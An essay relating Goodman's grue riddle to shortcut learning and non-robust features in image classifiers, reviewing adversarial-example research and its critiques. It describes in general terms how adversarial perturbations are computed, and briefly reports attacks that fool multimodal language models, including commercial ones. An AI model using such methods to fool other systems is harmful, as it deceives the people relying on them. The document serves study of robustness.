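# Non-robust features and shortcuts in image classifiers as test cases for Goodman's problem of projection

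## Goodman's riddle and the features image classifiers learn

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "panda", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer sets using labelled examples. Nobody specifies what a cow looks like, so the network learns whatever patterns in the examples predict the label, and these are often not the patterns a person would choose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which networks relied on the grass behind the animal, on surface texture much more than shape, or on fine patterns almost invisible to people.

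In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why, in reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones (induction), people may extend some descriptions but not others that fit the observed cases equally well. He called this the "new riddle of induction". Buckner (2020) argued in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the riddle bears on image classifiers because networks pick out features that people would never have thought to extend to new cases. Such a feature might be an artificial construction like Goodman's own examples, a by-product of the network's processing, or a real regularity that people miss.

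### Green and grue

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies any inference from past to future. Goodman set that question aside and asked what separates the inferences people regard as reasonable from those they regard as absurd.

Suppose every emerald examined before a certain time *t* has been green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman introduced the predicate "grue", which "applies to all things examined before *t* just in case they are green" and "to other things just in case they are blue".

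Goodman pointed out in *Problems and Projects* (1972) that his original definition of grue does not require anything to change colour, although many retellings have grue things turn from green to blue at *t*. A green emerald examined before *t* is grue, and it can stay green for ever and still be grue. An emerald not examined before *t* is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue since it formed.

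Every green emerald examined before *t* is also grue. Each observation that supports "all emeralds are green" therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" as well, and examining more emeralds before *t* doesn't help us decide between them. Yet the two hypotheses conflict about the first new emerald someone digs up after *t*, which will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

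No one takes the prediction of blue seriously. Goodman calls "green", but not "grue", *projectible*, meaning that its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases. Buckner remarks that this only names the solution until someone can say independently what makes a predicate projectible.

Goodman's problem also arises with nouns. He defined "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. All the emeroses seen so far have been green, so a careless reasoner could conclude that the roses examined after *t* will be green too. The adjective "green" is ordinary, but "emerose" groups things badly. This is closer to the situation of a program that has to learn what belongs under a label.

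The natural objection is that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replies with a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. The blue/green and grue/bleen vocabularies sort the same objects as follows.

| The object | In ordinary English | In the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
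| Examined before *t*, looks like grass | green | grue |
| Examined before *t*, looks like the sky | blue | bleen |
| Not examined before *t*, looks like grass | green | bleen |
| Not examined before *t*, looks like the sky | blue | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". For that speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Whether a word's definition mentions a time therefore depends on which vocabulary the speaker started with, so it gives no neutral reason to prefer one vocabulary to the other.

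Preferring "All emeralds are green" because it looks simpler has the same problem. Goodman's answer, as Aaronson (2011) reports it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, is that simplicity depends on the language. Scorzato (2025) generalizes the point in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. Any theory, however contrived, can be written as Ξ = 0 by defining a symbol Ξ (the Greek letter xi) that combines all of its assumptions. The theory then has only one hypothesis and could not be stated more briefly.

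Scorzato thinks the riddle can be solved by also requiring a theory to list basic quantities that scientists can measure directly, with each measurement giving a central value and a continuous range of error around it. A symbol like Ξ will generally fail that requirement. The proposal is serious, though by Scorzato's own account no solution has won wide acceptance in seventy years. Aaronson is less troubled by the riddle and says that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That seems right, but someone reasoning before *t* does not yet know which concepts fit the world.

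### Entrenchment and the sense of similarity

Goodman's answer was based on *entrenchment*, which depends on how often people have actually projected a predicate, or another predicate true of the same things, from observed cases to unobserved ones. Those predictions need not have come true. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, reasoners should keep the one whose predicates are much better entrenched. People have made predictions with "green" for as long as they have had the word, whereas nobody had made any with "grue" before Goodman invented it. The rule still allows new predicates, which science constantly needs, and counts against them only when hypotheses that use them conflict with better-entrenched ones.

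Many readers have found this unsatisfying. Buckner calls the conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since the record may reflect an accident of history. The conclusion is also awkward to apply to machines. A pattern that a network found last week, and that no language has a word for, has no record, but that is hardly a reason to think the pattern unreal.

In a later essay, Goodman (1984) still held that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as certain formal relations among its sentences. On his account, a valid induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid "no matter how true the conclusion". If that is correct, a long run of correct labels does not show that a classifier's categories are the right ones.

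W. V. Quine, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, tried to explain in "Natural Kinds" where good categories come from. He described a sense of similarity as "one of man's animal endowments". People find green things alike without being taught to, and Quine attributed this sense to natural selection in so far as it fits the regularities of nature. Ancestors who grouped things in ways that supported good predictions about food and danger tended to survive, which on this account helps explain why "green" is entrenched.

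Quine's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't solve the riddle. So far, natural selection has acted only on encounters before *t*, and creatures that grouped things by grue would have done equally well in all of them. The explanation gives someone who already accepts evolutionary biology a reason to trust inherited habits of sorting, but evolutionary biology itself rests on induction.

Quine also thought that people outgrow these habits. In his view, science replaces the immediate sense of similarity with standards drawn from its theories, and things then count as similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". Zoologists, for example, group whales with cows even though whales look more like fish. As a science matures, Quine thought, it gradually stops using the old notion of similarity. This second half of the essay matters for neural networks because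 the first half gives some reason to trust the features that people find natural, but no reason to think that these include all the useful ones.

### How a classifier learns, and what a test can show

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. A *feature* here is any function from an image to a number that a classifier can use as evidence for a label. Examples include the share of green pixels, a measure of how closely an edge in the picture resembles a horn, and a weighted sum over a hundred thousand pixels that no person would notice. A network computes many features in successive layers and combines them into a score for each possible label.

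Training sets the weights in these calculations. The computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The computer then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats the process over many batches. The procedure uses no information about what the labels mean, so it strengthens any features that reduce the loss, whether they belong to the animal, the field or the camera.

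To test whether a trained classifier works on new pictures, researchers normally split their collection at random before training. They use one part, the training set, to adjust the weights and hold back the other, the test set. Both parts then come from the same distribution, meaning that the same processes generated and selected their pictures. Geirhos and many others call such test data "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

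Testing a network on held-back photographs catches one sort of grue-like rule. A network could memorise its training photographs and give arbitrary answers to everything else, which researchers call overfitting. Its rule would have the structure of "grue", with "in the training set" in place of "examined before *t*". The held-back photographs correspond to emeralds first examined after *t*, and the network would do no better than chance on them.

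But the test cannot detect a rule that fails only on images from outside the source of the training and test sets. Suppose someone photographs farms in summer. Every cow in the photographs stands on grass, and no other large animal does; the remaining pictures show hens, dogs, tractors and empty fields. One possible rule labels cows "cow", and another gives that label to any large animal on grass. The two rules agree on every training photograph, and on every test photograph too, because those come from the same farms. They would give different answers for a cow on a beach or a horse in a meadow.

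A larger test set from the same farms would not help. If the two rules never disagree on pictures from those farms, they will score the same on a test of any size. If they disagree on one picture in ten thousand, a test of 1,000 photographs has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one such picture, and in the long run their accuracies can differ by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Geirhos and colleagues report that scaling up real datasets does not eliminate such problems either.

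The case closely parallels that of the emeralds, but differs in two ways. First, "large animal on grass" contains only familiar words that have long been used in predictions, so entrenchment does little to explain what is wrong with it. Second, a researcher who suspects that a network relies on the grass can test this immediately with a photograph of a cow on a beach, whereas no emerald examined before *t* could distinguish green from grue.

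Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

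The network used position even though shape fitted the data just as well and most people would have used shape. This is partly because training tends to favour functions that are simple for the network, and the common loss functions create little pressure to learn other features once a simple predictor works. Deng and Varzi (2019) observe in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* that in learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, the response to Goodman's riddle is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Goodman's reply applies here quite literally, because what counts as simple depends on the network's architecture, much as it depended on the vocabulary in the case of the emeralds. The network in the demonstration was fully connected, meaning that each unit in a layer has its own weight for every input, and such a network can easily use position. Geirhos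 and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have done so.

This group defined a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. The rule that labels any large animal on grass "cow" is a shortcut, and so is the position rule. The feature a shortcut uses can be visible, and its connection with the label can be real, since cows do tend to stand on grass. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what somebody wanted the system to learn, and the researchers accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

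Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The smell was as real a property of the walls as the colour, and in that maze the rats could navigate by it reliably.

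A change like the move from farm to beach is called a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. A shift can happen by accident, as when someone uses a classifier in a new place or with a new camera, or a researcher can create one to find out which rule a network has learned. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good test of this sort needs a clear right answer. White noise doesn't meet this requirement because, although it differs from photographs of animals, it has no correct label.

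An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that a classifier changes its label although people see no relevant difference. One way to make one is to apply the calculation used in training to the image's pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores, then shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction favours the wrong label. In a well-known case that Buckner reproduces, an altered photograph of a panda looked the same to people, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Geirhos and colleagues suggest treating such attacks as a worst-case distribution shift for a particular model. Such attacks reveal reliance on features that an ordinary change of scene might never disturb.

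### Three questions to put to a feature

If a feature doesn't predict the label on fresh data of the same kind, the network has probably fitted accidents of its training pictures, and its rule is grue-like in the plainest sense. If the feature does predict the label, the source of the data contains some real correlation, though that correlation may hold nowhere else.

Whether a feature remains predictive depends on which conditions change. Grass still predicts cows in the next county but not at the beach, and a feature that predicts well in every ordinary setting may still fail when an attacker alters the pixels.

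A pattern is more likely to be a by-product of one network if no other network responds to it. If networks with different architectures and different training pictures all respond to it and people do not, it is a better candidate for a regularity that people miss. Agreement among networks is weaker evidence when they are built alike, since they may share by-products.

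## Networks trained on images that look mislabelled

Early explanations of adversarial examples mostly treated them as faults. A network might have fitted chance patterns in its training pictures, or an image with thousands of pixel values might be changeable in so many ways that some small change always produces a wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label on new photographs. They trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to people and measured how well those networks labelled ordinary pictures. If adversarial changes exploited only faults, the networks should have learned nothing that helped with this task.

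### Useful features and robust features

The definitions cover the case of two classes, with the label *y* written as +1 or −1 (say +1 for cats and −1 for dogs), and *f*(*x*) stands for the value of a feature *f* on an image *x*. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over the data distribution is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by a thousand would make it look more informative. A feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ (rho) above zero, if

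E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over images and labels drawn from the distribution. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, so the average measures how strongly the feature and the label are correlated.

Now let an attacker add a change δ (delta) to each image, chosen from a set of permitted changes Δ(*x*). A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ (gamma) above zero, if

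E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

"Inf" means the lowest value that the attacker can reach with a permitted δ. A useful, non-robust feature is clearly positively correlated with the correct label on untouched images, but negatively correlated with it after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image, so on attacked images it is evidence for the wrong label.

If a feature *f* is a weighted sum of pixel values and an attacker can move the image by at most a distance ε (epsilon), the worst move lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) by ε times the length of the weight vector. The feature stays useful only if its correlation with the label exceeds that amount. Features are rescaled to have a variance of 1, so a pattern that varies little between natural images needs large weights. Such a pattern can therefore be easy to reverse even if it predicts the label very well. The definition doesn't mention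 human eyesight, so people may or may not be able to see a given non-robust feature.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial training* replaces each training image with the permitted version of it that gives the highest loss, which penalises reliance on features that an attacker can reverse. Below, a "robust network" means one trained this way.

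Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, each number shifts by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness.

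### A training set made from a robust network's features

Because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. The computer passes a training image, perhaps of a frog, through the robust network and records the features that the network uses for its decision, which are the numbers in the last layer before the scores. It then takes another training image at random, perhaps of a truck, and adjusts the pixels over a thousand small steps until the network produces nearly the same numbers as for the frog. The adjusted image goes into the new training set with the label "frog".

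Since the starting image is unrelated to the label, any feature that the robust network does not use should be useless in the new set. This assumes that the adjustments do not change those features, which the researchers could not guarantee. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without an attack. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

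| How the network was trained | Normal test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images made with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images made with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

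The same training method produced a fragile network from one set of images and a moderately robust one from another, so fragility depends partly on what the images contain. The control shows that the adjustment procedure alone does not make networks robust. Networks with other architectures gave the same pattern, so the new images were not just encoding the weights of the network that had helped to make them. The effect was only partial, however, because at the smaller attack size the new network reached 48 per cent accuracy, against 82 per cent for the network trained adversarially.

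### Wrong labels and correct predictions

A network might still learn non-robust features alongside the visible ones without needing them. To test whether non-robust features alone are enough to train a classifier, Ilyas and colleagues built two more training sets in which only those features should predict the correct label.

The researchers began with an ordinary network and a normal training image, and picked a target class for the image. They changed the pixels slightly to make the network favour the target class, pulled the image back if it went beyond the permitted distance from the original, and repeated this a hundred times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Afterwards, people might still see a photograph of a cat as a cat, while the network classified it as a deer. The researchers then labelled the image "deer" and added it to the new set.

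In the *random set*, the computer chose each image's target class at random. Cats were labelled as deer, trucks, frogs and everything else in equal numbers, so a network should learn almost nothing about the labels from what people see in the pictures. In the *permuted set*, the target was always the next class on the list. Every cat was labelled "deer", every deer "dog", and so on, with the last class relabelled as the first. What people see in these pictures does predict the label, but the label names the wrong class.

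The researchers trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger animal photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

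Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent. In the permuted Restricted ImageNet training set, the dog photographs carry the label "cat", which makes "cat" the most common label. If the test photographs are spread evenly over the 203 original ImageNet classes, a program that always answered "cat" would be right only about 2 per cent of the time. One that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent, because 118 of those classes are dogs. The networks' 64.4 per cent is only modestly higher, but their training labels gave them no reason to favour "dog".

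The permuted set provides better evidence, although networks trained on it score lower. Two rules fit its training images. Under the first, whatever looks like a cat is a "deer". Under the second, whatever contains the subtle pattern of a deer is a "deer". The rules agree on all the training images but conflict on an ordinary photograph of a cat, much as "green" and "grue" conflict on the first new emerald after *t*. Most people would have learned the first rule, and a network that learned it would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong.

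To see which rule the CIFAR-10 network had followed, the researchers also scored it against a test set with each label shifted by one class. Its answers matched the shifted labels, as the visible-content rule predicts, 16.2 per cent of the time and the true labels 43.7 per cent of the time. The remaining 40 per cent matched neither. The network thus relied more on the non-robust features, even though the visible ones also fitted the training labels well.

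A further control rules out the possibility that any small perturbation would have had the same effect. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the permuted set using a robust network instead of the ordinary one. Small changes seldom alter a robust network's output, so these perturbations could not put strong non-robust features of the target class into the image. A new network trained on that set learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, scoring 5.8 per cent on the true labels and 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones.

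The results also carried over to photographs from outside the original collection. CIFAR-10.1 is a later test set, with a slightly different distribution, that other researchers gathered to check whether classifiers had become too closely tuned to the original test set. Networks trained on the permuted set scored 44 per cent on it, and those trained on the random set scored 55 per cent. Both scores were higher than expected from the usual relation between scores on the two test sets. This is good evidence against overfitting, the most obvious way for a rule to be grue-like. It does not show how well the features would work under a larger change of conditions.

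Later work has repeated the basic finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces it on CIFAR-10 for both the random and the permuted set, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same relabelling test to five collections of small medical images.

### Leakage from visible features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a weakness of the random set. An attack that pushes an image towards "deer" may slightly strengthen the robust features of deer as well as the non-robust ones. Since the visible content of the set is otherwise unrelated to the labels, a network could learn from even a faint trace of these robust features.

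For example, suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. The attack moves the feature towards the assigned label, so a cat labelled "cat" has the value 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" has 0.9, while dogs have −1.1 if labelled "dog" and −0.9 if labelled "cat". With *y* = 1 for the label "cat" and −1 for "dog", the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the four cases is now 0.1. A network could learn the correct connection from this small positive correlation.

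If the labels are swapped systematically, as in the permuted set, every cat has the label "dog" and the value 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and the value −0.9. Counting "cat" as 1 and "dog" as −1, the average of label times value is −0.9. The attack has weakened the misleading correlation slightly, but the robust feature still strongly indicates the wrong class.

Goh measured the leak with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be proved by calculation. On normal test images, a linear model that used only these features scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random set, which is well above chance, and 6.81 per cent after training on the permuted set, which is below chance. Goh compared the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88 per cent, but in the final version of the study 87.9 per cent is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the matching CIFAR-10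 total is 63.3 per cent. Goh stressed that 23.5 per cent is a weak lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear model can.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the objection to the random set and said it was one of their main reasons for building the permuted set. As a control, they also built the random set with a robust network, which should leave little except leaked robust features to learn from, and a new network trained on it still reached 25.2 per cent accuracy. The 63.3 per cent figure therefore overstates how much a network learns from non-robust features alone. The objection does not undermine the permuted result, because leakage there would have to overcome a much stronger correlation in the opposite direction.

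### Patterns in the photographs or traces of the first network

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) raises a different objection, accepting that the permuted set works but disputing the reason. It describes natural images as lying on a thin sheet inside the space of possible pixel grids. In this model, training bends the boundary between two labels so that it runs close to the sheet, dipping just below the images of cats and rising just above those of bowls of guacamole, the paper's two classes.

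An attacker can make the network classify a cat image as guacamole by pushing it a short way down through the boundary, or a guacamole image as a cat by pushing it a short way up. Suppose a second network is trained on the pushed images with their new labels. Its boundary needs to pass just above the displaced cats, which are labelled guacamole, and just below the displaced guacamole, which is labelled cat. The original cats lie above this boundary, on the "cat" side, and the original guacamole lies below it. The second network therefore labels ordinary photographs correctly, even if the pushes have nothing to do with how cats and guacamole differ in nature.

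On this account, the perturbation reflects where an image lay relative to the first network's boundary. Ilyas and colleagues hold instead that it adds features that photographs of the target class really contain. Eric Wallace raised a related worry that the second network might in effect be copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues answered that copying the first network's features was exactly their hypothesis, and that a network copying features with no predictive value would do badly on the test set. This is right, but the geometric account allows good test results even if the perturbation contains no predictive features, so accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which account is correct.

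The training described so far is *supervised*, meaning that it uses labelled examples. Self-supervised methods train a network without human labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are hardly usable in three such methods, and treats these features as shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical case in which they could describe the fragility exactly. The data form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points, centred at μ (mu) and −μ, with the same spread, given by a matrix Σ (sigma). The best rule for classifying a new point *x* takes the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It weights each direction by the distance between the centres divided by the variance, so a small but very consistent difference gets a large weight.

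Suppose each image consists of two independent measurements. The coarse one averages 4 in one class and −4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. The fine one averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fine measurement separates the classes better because its averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with one for the coarse measurement. The best rule uses both and is right 98.7 per cent of the time.

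If an attacker can move each point by 0.4, the accuracy of that rule falls to about 9 per cent, because a shift of 0.4 can turn a typical fine measurement of 0.2 into −0.2. Such a shift has little effect on a rule that uses only the coarse measurement, which would be right 84 per cent of the time without the attack and 82 per cent with it.

Distance means something different for the data and for the attacker. In the data's own metric, called the Mahalanobis distance, one counts in standard deviations, and a shift of 0.4 is four units along the fine measurement but only a tenth of a unit along the coarse one. The attacker's metric is ordinary straight-line distance, in which both shifts cost the same. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch. If the attacker pays a penalty *C* for distance, the extra loss that the attack causes is the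 sum, over all directions, of

(1 + 1/(*C*σ − 1))² − 1

where σ is the variance in that direction and *C*σ is greater than 1. A direction with a very small variance makes the fraction large and contributes most of the damage. For a fixed total variance, the loss is lowest when the variance is equal in every direction, which is when the two metrics agree apart from scale.

A second theorem describes adversarial training in this model. The rule still learns the correct centres, but the spread it learns is a blend of the true spread and a perfectly round one, and it becomes rounder as the attacker gets stronger. In the illustration, the rule would treat the fine measurement as noisier than it is and give it less weight. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a *prior* (an assumption, not drawn from the data, about which features to trust).

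People choose the attacker's metric as a rough stand-in for their judgements of which images are nearly the same. Quine's sense of similarity played the same role for emeralds. The data in this example support using the fine measurement, and the only reason against it is someone's decision that small shifts should not matter. This is why the researchers call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". That seems a fair description of the model, though people may have good reasons for the decision, for instance if an attacker or a new camera could shift the fine measurement.

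It is less certain how far the model applies to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier on simple Gaussian data can reach perfect test accuracy even after an arbitrarily strong adversary has distorted its training data, which is not true of CIFAR-10. The theorems show how useful features can be fragile, but they do not establish that the fragile features of real photographs arise in this way.

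### Fine detail that looks blank

The geometric account could explain the results on the random and permuted sets because a trained network helped to make those images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used a fixed mathematical filter instead of a trained network. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark, with broad waves (low frequencies) for large areas of colour and narrow waves (high frequencies) for fine detail. A *high-pass filter* removes the broad waves and keeps the narrow ones.

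Yin and colleagues applied a severe high-pass filter to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and trained and tested networks on the result. The filtered pictures look almost blank to people, but the networks' top guess was still right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. With a low-pass filter instead, which left only soft blobs of colour, the top guess was right over 30 per cent of the time.

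So photographs contain patterns that predict their labels and that people barely see, and no classifier put them there. A camera or a file format might have introduced them, since the filter keeps whatever fine detail is in the stored picture. The experiment also doesn't show that adversarial perturbations use the same patterns. Yin and colleagues thought a connection likely, and found that perturbations made for ordinarily trained networks contain more high-frequency content than those made for robust ones.

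The researchers could make the "nearly invisible" filtered detail visible by rescaling the pixel values to increase the contrast. People miss much of it because it is faint, which is a more ordinary limitation than being unable to form the relevant concept. Structures that people can see only through a microscope are not considered grue-like for that reason.

The same work shows why any claim of robustness should always specify the changes it covers, since a feature that survives small pixel changes may fail in fog. Adversarial training moved networks away from fine detail and towards broad patterns. They were more accurate on images with random noise, but on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast their accuracy was 55.29 per cent, against 85.66 per cent for an ordinarily trained network.

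### How far the claim goes

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests more than Engstrom and colleagues intended, and they listed two claims they had not meant to make. The first is that adversarial examples can never come from faults. But overfitting can produce them too, and Preetum Nakkiran, one of the commenters, had constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. The second is that the dataset alone is responsible. But a dataset might contain fragile, predictive features that only certain architectures can learn.

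Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard attacks work at least partly by reversing features that help to classify untouched images. If so, removing overfitting and other faults will not make networks robust while those features remain available and training rewards their use. Goh pointed out that the formal definition is broader than this idea, since it also covers features made by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that such combinations could not explain the result with permuted labels, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the network would then learn the useful part under the wrong label.

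The most secure finding for the question of projection is that a network trained on pictures whose labels don't match their visible content can still classify new natural photographs far better than chance. What it learned therefore also works outside the training pictures. The relabelling experiments only partly settle whether the perturbations contain patterns of the target class or traces of the first network's decision boundary.

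### Adversarial vulnerability in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since 2019, but the networks it produces still mislabel many attacked images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker who may change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In April 2026 the top-ranked network, from 2024, labelled 93.68 per cent of normal images correctly and 73.71 per cent of attacked ones. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scored 94.78 and 0.0 per cent.

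Robust models are usually less accurate on normal images, as one would expect if training has removed useful features. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. A robust model was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, each time by less than half a point. The pattern fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues but does not prove it, since adversarial training is also a harder task and may reduce accuracy for that reason.

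Systems that combine vision with a language model have the same weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks reduced the performance of standard open models to near zero. The weakness was mainly in the image-processing component, and replacing it with one that had undergone large-scale adversarial training helped considerably. Attackers do not always need access to the model's weights. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

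Even the networks that best resist attack do not classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which kept about 62 per cent accuracy under attack. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the four confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the human choice about half the time on the images made to set it against another classifier. This result is less damning than it may seem, because people had to side with one of the two classifiers each time, so the pair's rates of agreement with people had to average 50 per cent.

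Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images, allow a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Adversarial training removes many of the features that small pixel changes can reverse, but people do not necessarily use the features that remain.

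## Whether other networks learn the same features

An adversarial example, a photograph altered to fool one network, often fools others too, and may even fool a network that has a different architecture and learned from different pictures. Researchers call this *transfer*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that it happens because networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses these features for one network also reverses them for others.

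If that is right, transfer is evidence about the photographs, but the evidence is weaker when the networks share an architecture, a training method or starting weights.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with their permuted set, in which every altered image carries the label of the next class. They made the set with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional architecture, and trained networks of five architectures on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the set. Shared features would produce this pattern, but so might a general resemblance between some architectures and the ResNet-50.

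### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that do not transfer. The standard attack changes an image *x* in small steps that lower L(*f*, *x*, *t*), the loss of the target network *f* when the wrong label *t* counts as correct. Nakkiran added a second term and lowered the sum

L(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average of L(*fᵢ*, *x*, *y*)

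where *y* is the true label and the *fᵢ* are ten other networks. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. All eleven were ResNet-18s (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights.

Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. Nakkiran also repeated the permuted-label experiment with each attack and scored the resulting networks on ordinary photographs, against both the true labels and labels shifted by one class.

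| Limit on the change | Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the images: true labels | Accuracy after training on the images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value by up to 8/255 (L∞) | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each value by up to 8/255 (L∞) | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean distance of 2.5 (L2) | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
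| Euclidean distance of 2.5 (L2) | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every photograph can be changed slightly in a way that fools one network but rarely fools another. A network trained on these altered images with the wrong labels learns to match the visible content to those labels, as a person would. Some adversarial examples are therefore by-products of a single network, and the method of attack determines which kind an attacker finds. Engstrom and colleagues saw this as further support for the link between transfer and features, because a new network also learned nothing useful from the images that did not transfer.

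The table's results are harder to interpret than they appear. Lowering the ten networks' loss on the true label keeps features of the wrong class out of the image, but it also strengthens whatever those networks use to recognise the true class, probably including its non-robust features. When Nakkiran relabelled a cat as "deer", both the visible cat and the fine pattern of a cat went with the label "deer", which made a new network more likely to learn the shifted labels. The strengthening would also help new networks resist the attack. Nakkiran mentions a variant that instead subtracts the ten networks' pull towards the wrong label, but prefers the first version because it works better for larger changes.

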